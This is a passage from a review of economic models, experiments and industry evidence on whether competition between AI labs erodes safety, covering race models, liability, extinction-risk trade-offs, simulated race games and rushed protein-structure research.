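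This is because the two remaining labs still compete with each other. With the careful lab almost out of the race, each now has about an even chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, but by Gan's formula their hurdle for a month of delay falls only from about 8.3% to about 7.5%. A smaller cut is only slightly more effective in proportion. One lab that cuts its research to 10% achieves 30% of what a common limit of 10% would. Rivals may not slow down at all. When all three labs are nearly level, rivals slow in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so a very small cut has no effect on them, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

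A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last either, because every lab would gain by breaking it. At 0.06% research, a further month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing lab wants.

### Publishing everything, or auditing safety

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow labs to the same pace as a common rule would. If every lab published each capability finding at once, no lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help a lab win the prize.

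Sharing every finding also removes the uncounted harm. When labs work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the harm it does to the three businesses. When they share everything, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as the same effort from all three would, and adds a third as much hazard. Each lab then faces the same ratio of benefit to danger as the whole industry, so it wants the pace that is best for all of them. In most industries people would count this as a drawback of sharing inventions, because it takes away a reason to invest in them.

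Gan doesn't explain why a lab would publish. A lab that holds back a finding gains the lead that the contest rewards, so full openness would need enforcement as much as a speed limit would. Even an honest lab that published after a delay would have a head start until then, which would bring back part of the contest.

Safety audits like those in the White House Accord do not change the reward for speed. Gan considers audits that make every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. Racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

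Gan's calculations probably overstate this response, since spending 25% on safety and 75% on capability research again leaves nothing for customers. They give reason to doubt that safety spending will slow a race, but because Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, they don't measure how much danger good auditors could prevent.

### When two firms can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. A firm's top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached.

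Suppose safety advances at a speed of 0.5. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by 1. Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 0.5 to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the constant hazard is below 0.5, the faster growth is worth the risk to the firms, and they can't sustain restraint. Both firms do better when both race than when both hold back, so this race involves no bias toward speed, though the public might well object.

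A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up more: 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the hazard is above 1, slowing down is still worthwhile, so racing forever is no longer the best response to a rival that does the same. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather keep pace with safety, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by waiting until the rival catches up, so it races, although the difference is only 1.5%.

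Restraint also has to begin early. If the leading firm's AI is already far more capable than safety research can handle, the firm would have to pause for a long time, while its existing AI remained dangerous and its profits stopped growing. It may prefer to keep racing even though its rival would have cooperated. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms then gain less speed by racing.

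Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has built up even after the rival finds out and starts racing too. With the numbers above, a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives these payoffs:

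| Lag before the rival finds out | Racing in secret | Keeping pace with safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Firms start to gain from cheating when the lag reaches about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so we can't convert this into months. The lag matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is lower, restraint fails at any lag, and when it is higher, restraint can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh argue that within this range, firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their unreleased work. Their calculation assumes that an AI causes no danger until its developer deploys it, which leaves out accidents with models used only inside a lab.

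In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, only further development creates danger, so once both firms stop, they are safe with what they already have. They find that competition can push the firms further than a monopolist would go, but only up to a limit if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. That limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would never advance again. There is no such limit if the firms are too slow to detect a stop, or if neither has much confidence that the other is rational.

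### What the three groups agree on

In the models of Gan, of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, sharing the danger doesn't reliably stop a race. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, who also get part of the safety benefit. Under some conditions in each model, the labs would be better off if they all slowed down.

Greater danger discourages racing in both models. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it makes racing harder to sustain. In Gan's, if the contest is held fixed, a higher hazard makes each month of delay more valuable, so labs slow down. Gan's labs put 50% of their compute into capability research whether the risk is 25% or 75% only because Gan adjusts the contest each time to produce the same speed. How hard labs race in either model therefore depends on how dangerous they believe their work is, and labs that underestimate the danger will race when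 they would have done better to hold back.

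## When competition rewards safety, and when speed is worth its risk

The models in the last two sections mostly leave out customers, who might refuse to buy from a careless lab and so give competing labs a reason to be careful. They also leave out most of what the public loses by waiting for better AI. If those losses are large enough, a fast pace could be right even if rivalry caused it.

### Why a lab would pay for safety

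Suppose testing costs a lab $2 per customer and saves each customer $5 in trouble. If customers can tell a tested model from an untested one, they will pay up to $5 more for it, so the lab gains by testing. Competition strengthens this incentive, because unhappy customers can go elsewhere. Askell and colleagues note that economists who study product safety generally accept that markets reward safety when buyers are well informed. An unsafe product can also damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has good reason to be careful.

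Some safety work also makes the product better. A business that lets an AI model send its emails or make payments wants the model to follow instructions and stop when told to, and so do safety researchers. Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release models has improved alignment tools relies on this overlap. But the overlap covers only the faults that customers experience. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon does little for an ordinary customer, and it irritates biologists when the model refuses their legitimate questions. Competition for customers should therefore make models more reliable, but not necessarily less dangerous to everyone else.

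Even when these incentives are too weak to prevent a race, they limit how far safety can fall. A lab stops cutting corners once it would lose more in customers, fines and damages than it would gain from speed. Askell and colleagues expected that safety could fall further at AI labs than at drug companies, partly because there was very little AI-specific law in 2019, though California and New York have since passed some.

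### Where the incentives run out

If customers can't tell which model is the tested one, they pay the same for both, and the lab that skips testing saves $2 on each of them. Askell and colleagues point out that passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software either, and that neural networks are hard to explain. Waiting to see which products fail doesn't protect buyers from a failure that is catastrophic the first time. The lab may also not know how dangerous its model is. An overconfident lab will spend too little on safety even if it would bear the whole loss itself.

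The incentive weakens further when a product harms outsiders, because they don't choose it. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles that might have had a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. In AI, a court may buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant suffers if the software is biased. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might want regulation because, without liability or rules against misuse, safeguards can cost it more than they bring in.

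Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $0.5 billion because the accident would bankrupt it. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on preventing the accident, even though that would avoid five times as much expected damage. Compulsory insurance helps only as far as insurers can pay. For the largest accidents, rules that apply before release are more promising than lawsuits afterwards.

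Stronger liability can also discourage useful products. Gans (2024), a different economist from Gan, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The drop suggests that companies respond strongly to liability, but it doesn't show whether the missing inventions would have been dangerous or valuable.

### When trust is enough

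Labs could also agree to be careful. Say a lab gets A if both labs are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone cuts corners, and D if both do. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, Askell and colleagues' condition for being careful itself is:

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D

Five changes therefore make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), a larger reward when everyone is careful (a higher A), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher B), a smaller gain from cheating (a lower C), and a worse result when everyone cheats (a lower D).

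In the two-lab example from the first section, trust alone doesn't make labs careful, because skipping tests was worth 10 more whatever the rival did. Now suppose a lab gets 50 if both labs are careful (A), 20 if only it is careful (B), 45 if only it skips tests (C) and 30 if both skip them (D). Being careful is now better if the rival is careful but worse if the rival skips tests, so a lab will be careful only if it puts the chance of a careful rival (p) above two thirds. If safety-minded customers then switch to whichever lab is careful and raise B to 35, being careful is better however little a lab trusts its rival. Customers who reward safety can therefore do more than promises between labs.

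As in the race models, a close contest makes cooperation harder. Disagreement about the danger also makes it harder, because the less worried lab thinks it has less to lose by cheating, and the other labs know this.

A sharp acceleration in AI progress can also raise the gain from cheating. In *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* (2026), the philosopher argues that when progress is steady, a lab that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind. If progress accelerates sharply, the first lab whose AI can improve itself could get many effective years ahead. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress also makes the race more like a single round, with little time for a lab to earn trust or punish a rival that breaks it.

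### Growth against the risk of extinction

Whether companies move too fast for the public's good depends partly on what the public gains from AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue with an AI that could make people much richer but could also kill everyone.

In the simpler of two models, using the AI raises consumption at a rate of g a year and carries a yearly risk of extinction, δ. Society should keep using it until:

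value of a year of life = g/δ

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 times a person's annual consumption, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their annual consumption. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop at once.

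People value life more as they get richer, because extra money matters less to them, and the answer depends mostly on how quickly this happens. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of a year of life then reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious and equally standard assumption, it reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so society stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

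Under the cautious assumption, wellbeing has an upper limit. If death counts as 0 and an average American life today counts as 6, a life of infinite wealth counts as only 7. In Jones's second model, where society takes the whole risk at once, it should therefore accept at most a 7.1% chance of extinction even for infinite wealth, and at most 4.9% for growth of 10% a year.

If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. So the strongest case for speed in these models comes from medicine, and it depends on AI actually lowering death rates.

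Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and the two models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the analysis to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause was best in some cases. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk.

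A society could be right to develop AI and still spend far too little on making it safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years and that spending could in principle halve it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. The figure depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows.

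### Waiting to learn about the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add learning. Society doesn't know whether a new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector of the economy, such as education, should adopt the technology once:

this year's gain in output > chance of a disaster this year × chance that the sector can't switch back × loss from being stuck

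In the example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, so the expected loss in the first year is 0.5% (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of the loss from being stuck.

If the damage in a sector would be three times its output and the technology improves by 2.6% a year, being stuck with the technology means losing the equivalent of 193 years of today's output, with later years discounted. The expected loss in the first year is 96% of a year's output. Since the technology starts out no better than the old one, the sector should wait. As years pass without a disaster, the danger looks smaller and the benefit grows, and after about 40 years every sector should have adopted it.

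If the technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. In the same sector, the loss from being stuck rises from 193 to 1,050 years of output. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

The case for waiting assumes that some sectors can't switch back and that society learns just as quickly however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI, which favours adopting it sooner, especially if they can reverse the decision. Iterative deployment is based on the same reasoning. Both could be right about different dangers.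 A few thousand users might be enough to expose a chatbot's bad advice, but an effect on elections might appear only after millions of people rely on the chatbot, when switching back is hardest.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If the damage in a sector were four times its output and the company bore half of that damage, the tax needed to correct its incentive would start at 71% of the new technology's output. The model has only one company per sector, so rivalry does not cause the premature adoption, and an agreement among companies would not prevent it.

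The sectors where a new technology could do the most harm may be the first to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. If a government can't tax each sector separately, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough.

### The deaths that delay would cause

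Acemoglu and Lensman count the harm from delay in lost output, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts it in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might cure ageing and most disease. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now, with a probability x of killing everyone, gives people more years on average than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

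These limits are so high because the only alternative is never. Bostrom then lets society wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long to delay a launch if the yearly death rate is 1 in 40 before a successful launch and 1 in 1,400 after it. If launching today carries a 20% risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is only 8.1 months. Waiting a full year would lower the risk to 18%, but about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime. If the risk is 50% and halves each year, the best wait is 3.9 years.

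The short waits depend on counting only people who are alive now. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys it first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. If the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time that risk is just under 1%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept even more. Better forecasts of AI risk wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives count.

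Bostrom's paper favours developing AI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for some months or a few years, because researchers could learn much more about safety once they had the finished system to study. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

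Competition provides the fast development that Bostrom wants, but it makes that safety pause difficult. A leading lab can use its lead for extra safety work, but Bostrom estimates that any lead today is only a few months. If the best pause lasts 1.3 years, as it does in several of the paper's scenarios, the leader would have to let its rivals overtake it or persuade them to pause too.

A badly designed pause could also do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI leapt ahead when the pause ended. Whoever controlled the launch might also postpone it indefinitely. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent that, which is a point in favour of competition. But the best pace depends on how many people would die during the wait and how quickly safety research progresses. The pace of a race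 depends instead on how close the rivals are and how much they stand to win, so even when speed is worth its risk, a race would reach the best pace only by luck.

### Conditions that favour speed or safety

The first seven conditions below affect what companies choose, and the next three affect what is best for the public. The last three can work in either direction.

| Condition | Direction | Reason |
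|---|---|---|
| Early products keep their customers | Speed | A delay costs lasting sales |
| Progress accelerates sharply | Speed | A small lead can become a huge one |
| Buyers can't judge the danger | Speed | A safer model doesn't sell for more |
| Harm falls on outsiders or exceeds what a company can pay | Speed | The company avoids most of the cost |
| Customers notice faults and can switch | Safety | A careless company loses sales |
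| Safety work makes the product more useful | Safety | The work helps pay for itself |
| Labs meet repeatedly and can check on each other | Safety | A lab that cheats loses its rivals' cooperation |
| People can't reverse the damage, but can learn about it without wide use | Safety | Waiting reveals the danger before people are stuck with it |
| Only use reveals the harms, and people can reverse them | Speed | Earlier use means earlier correction |
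| AI would greatly lengthen lives | Speed | People die during the delay |
| Labs know each other's capabilities | Open | They may relax if far apart, or cut corners if close |
| The technology improves faster | Open | Both its benefits and its possible damage grow |
| Safety research improves faster | Open | Waiting achieves more, but a shorter wait may be enough |

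## Experiments with people in simulated races

Experimenters can test the race models by paying people according to the result of a simulated race. The experiment closest to the AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. Han also co-wrote the model of short and long races that inspired the task. Participants often took risks, especially after a rival had. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk they would have taken without one. Older experiments compare people who compete with people who don't, and in some of them competition made people more careful.

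### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which took them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but when the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

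Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The table shows the average earnings that the rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows how often participants played Unsafe.

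| Cap on the risk | Each player, if both are always Safe | Each player, if both are always Unsafe | A player who takes one Unsafe step against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the 10% cap, two players lose nothing by both racing. At the higher caps, racing loses them most of their earnings, but each is still strongly tempted to take a single Unsafe step. Against a Safe rival, that step wins the whole prize, and one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10% even under the 90% cap. The rival then gets only about 9 units, but can expect about 54 if it draws level by taking one Unsafe step too.

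### Matching a rival's risk

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting any data, which stops researchers from fitting predictions to results. They expected more Safe play under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but found no difference. A winner who played Unsafe 56% of the time had about a one-in-three chance of a setback under the 60% cap and a one-in-two chance under the 90% cap, but this didn't seem to affect what people chose. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles did not play Unsafe more often.

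The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It played Unsafe more often than the other two groups, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

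The paper's other findings, from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, are exploratory: the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the data. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) by e^0.607, or about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival.

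The preregistered regression, which was designed to test attitudes to risk, gives a smaller effect. It multiplies the odds by 1.3, which would raise a probability of 50% to 57%, and the p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This regression gives each pair its own baseline, so if two players have settled into playing Unsafe, it attributes part of that to the pair instead of treating every round as a new response. But the players may have settled there because they were responding to each other, so the smaller estimate could be too low.

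Under these rules, copying a rival's Unsafe move was often the sensible reply, as the difference between 54 units and 9 shows. Players didn't need any special fear of losing to do it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people notice and follow such incentives than that rivalry distorts their judgement.

### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. In the fullest regression, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.3, with a p-value of 0.048. Leaving out the player's first-round move shrinks the effect and raises the p-value to 0.113. Even the stronger estimate applies only when both players had just played Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates show slightly more Unsafe play by those who were ahead. The average across all situations also shows more Unsafe play by those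 who were ahead.

If falling behind makes people take risks, that effect might be hard to see, because people who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look reckless. The regressions can't fully separate the two effects, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

They also built an evolutionary model with the three strategies from Han's earlier model and a fourth that starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. Under the 90% cap, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, which would keep them Safe throughout. The participants were far less careful. One possible reason for the difference is that none of the four strategies allows a player to stay Safe for most of the race and then take a single Unsafe step, the most tempting plan in the table above. The model roughly matches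 the experiment when imitation is noisy, but the researchers had chosen its strategies to fit what they had already seen.

A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would endanger a rival or the public to win, which is the more worrying possibility with AI.

### Competing and not competing

To find out what competition adds, an experimenter has to give some people the same task without it. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units in each of nine rounds and let them stake as much as they liked on a gamble. They had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and otherwise lost it. Some students simply kept what they earned. Others competed in groups of three for a prize of 600 kroner, which went to whoever had the most units at the end. Some students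 chose a stake and saw the results every round, while others did so only every third round. Competitors saw their opponents' results too. The average stakes were:

| | Paid individually | Competing for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 49 | 60 |
| Every third round | 59 | 55 |

Competition raised the average stake by 11 units when students chose and saw results every round. When they did so every third round, competition lowered the average stake by 4 units, or by 10 excluding the last three rounds. The drop over all nine rounds could be due to chance, but a regression that accounts for repeated choices by the same student confirms that the effect of competition depended on how often students got feedback.

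Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, studied something closer to pre-release testing. They asked 400 students at Florida State University to guess whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. The students could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before each guess, but only 100 in total, so checking more cards per guess meant making fewer guesses. They gained a point for each right guess and lost one for each wrong guess. Some students earned a flat $1.50 a point. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 a point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50.

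Competition had no reliable effect on average. Students who knew nothing about their rivals' progress checked slightly more when competing, making about 1.2 fewer guesses out of roughly 13, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.092). Students who could see their rivals' scores, their rivals' checking or both hurried when competing, making about one more guess (p = 0.011), as in the race models where publicity is harmful.

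The students weren't necessarily hurrying too much. A student who turned over ten cards and made one guess could expect to gain 0.59 points, compared with 0.83 for two guesses with five cards each. The fastest strategy therefore had the highest expected score, with or without competition, and a wrong guess harmed nobody else. Brookins and colleagues show that visible rivals can make people check less, but in this task checking less was usually an improvement.

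They also describe a later experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy, a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. Students still took more risk as the number of competitors grew. Competition can also stop people from helping each other. In *The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations*, participants shared information less often when they competed for a tiny bonus, even though sharing freely would have earned them more than the bonus.

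### Leaders and followers

Being behind had a much clearer effect in Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournament than in the AI race game. When students saw results every round, those behind staked 68 units on average and leaders staked 47. Second and last place paid the same, so a student who was behind had little to lose by gambling. An AI company that was behind would have as much reason to gamble only if coming second were worth almost nothing. When students chose their stakes every third round, those behind staked more than leaders only in the final three rounds.

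Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, found that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two contestants' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, a leader can protect the lead by taking the same gamble as the follower. If the gambles are independent, copying gives less protection, because the leader's gamble can fail while the follower's succeeds. When AI labs use similar methods, the leader may therefore feel safest copying its closest rival, even if that means skipping the same tests.

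A company can also speed up by spending more, without giving up any safety. Experiments on patent races study this kind of effort by having players invest in research, with the first to finish winning. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of such races and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the leader did not come to dominate as the gap widened. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players tried hardest when they were level, leaders tried somewhat less, and followers tried least. A close race therefore seems to bring out the most effort, while the tournament results suggest that people who fall behind prefer to gamble. However, the tournaments and patent races were different games with different prizes, and players in the patent races could not save time by being careless.

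### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Players in laboratory experiments have only one or two choices, while those in role-play exercises can also steal research, sign treaties or start a war. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of usually two or three people represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, they choose policies and divide their research effort between projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

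Most of the games took place at universities, think tanks, training courses and student groups, and four were for AI companies. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to worry about AI.

Companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. They put most of their effort into making AI more capable and rushed to address safety near the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with large research resources chose to cheat.

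No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This is surprising because many players knew about the dangers, and at least one team argued for safety in almost every game. But players don't have to live with the consequences of releasing a dangerous AI in a game, and teams often reached the most advanced AI only on the final turn, when waiting would have meant giving up the chance to win.

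The game's design also makes some of these outcomes more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. The paper reports the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly uses phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games" instead of counts. Games tended to end better when players paused early or governments cooperated, but the facilitators' judgement helped to decide how each game ended.

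Like the AI race experiment, these games had no version without rivals, so they are more useful for suggesting what to test than for showing the effect of rivalry. For example, an experimenter could let some teams continue after the final turn, or give a leading team no competitor, and see whether anyone then chose to wait.

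## What competition did to safety in other industries and in science

Scientists race for their careers, and hospitals, airlines and aircraft makers compete with lives at stake. Their records can show how rivalry affects safety when the potential losses are greater than the few pounds at stake in a laboratory race. Studies have linked competition to rushed research and lenient car inspections, but also to fewer deaths in English hospitals. Much of the difference seems to depend on what competitors had to offer to win.

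### Racing to publish a protein's shape

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear that another team will publish first. They used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins they have worked out. These shapes help explain what each protein does and which drugs might bind to it, and the archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data.

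Nobody records that fear, so Hill and Stein estimated how sought-after each protein was by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the predictions on facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile with proteins at the 10th. The sought-after proteins had about a 10% chance of being in a race between teams, compared with 6% for the others. Scientists working on the sought-after proteins took two and a half months less to get from data to finished structure, a stage that typically lasts about 1.8 years for the less sought-after ones. Their structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

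That gap is roughly 0.35 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in resolution, the size of the finest detail a structure shows. The median structure has a resolution of 2.2 ångströms, and designing a drug generally requires 2.5 or lower. About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs don't meet that requirement, so a gap of this size can determine whether a structure is useful for medicine.

Sought-after proteins might be harder to solve, which could also explain the lower quality of their structures. Adjusting for protein size, a fair guide to difficulty, narrows the quality gap by only about a tenth. A better test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have less to lose if a rival publishes first. If difficulty explained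 the whole gap, it would be just as large in these groups. Their sought-after structures were worse by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 at other labs, and Hill and Stein attribute the 0.4 difference to competition. Using the same method, they estimate that competition shortened the work by more than four months.

This comes close to measuring a bias toward speed, because Hill and Stein treat the genomics groups as a stand-in for scientists who care about knowledge rather than credit. They consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, since the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

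On average, the genomics groups deposited their structures about a year sooner than other labs, mostly because they seldom waited to write a paper, and the quality of their structures was higher. They also worked on smaller and simpler proteins. Unlike other labs, which spent less time on the sought-after proteins, the genomics groups spent slightly longer on them.

The link between competition and lower quality was weaker for actual races. Structures that two teams raced to finish were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, a statistically insignificant difference. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists working in secret and responding to the chance of a rival, which a record of actual races captures poorly. They therefore also compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. This comparison again links competition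 to lower quality, but it assumes that human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined a project with some preliminary results. Those told that another team was very probably working on it expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, fell by only 3.4%. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields found broadly similar results. People may understate how many corners they would cut, but the results are also consistent with scientists saving most of the time by working harder or dropping other projects.

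Scientists who come second in these races still gain a good deal. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a project that comes second is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and its paper gets 21% fewer citations. The scientists hurried anyway, so a race can lower quality even without the all-or-nothing prize in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Later teams closed about three quarters of the gap, which Hill and Stein measured by replacing each structure with the best version that anyone eventually deposited. But improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch, which costs about $120,000. They estimate that racing has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in repeated work since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in the cost per structure. Iterative deployment of AI also relies on repair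 after release. That may be cheap when a company can fix a fault with an update, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weights model that other people have already downloaded.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

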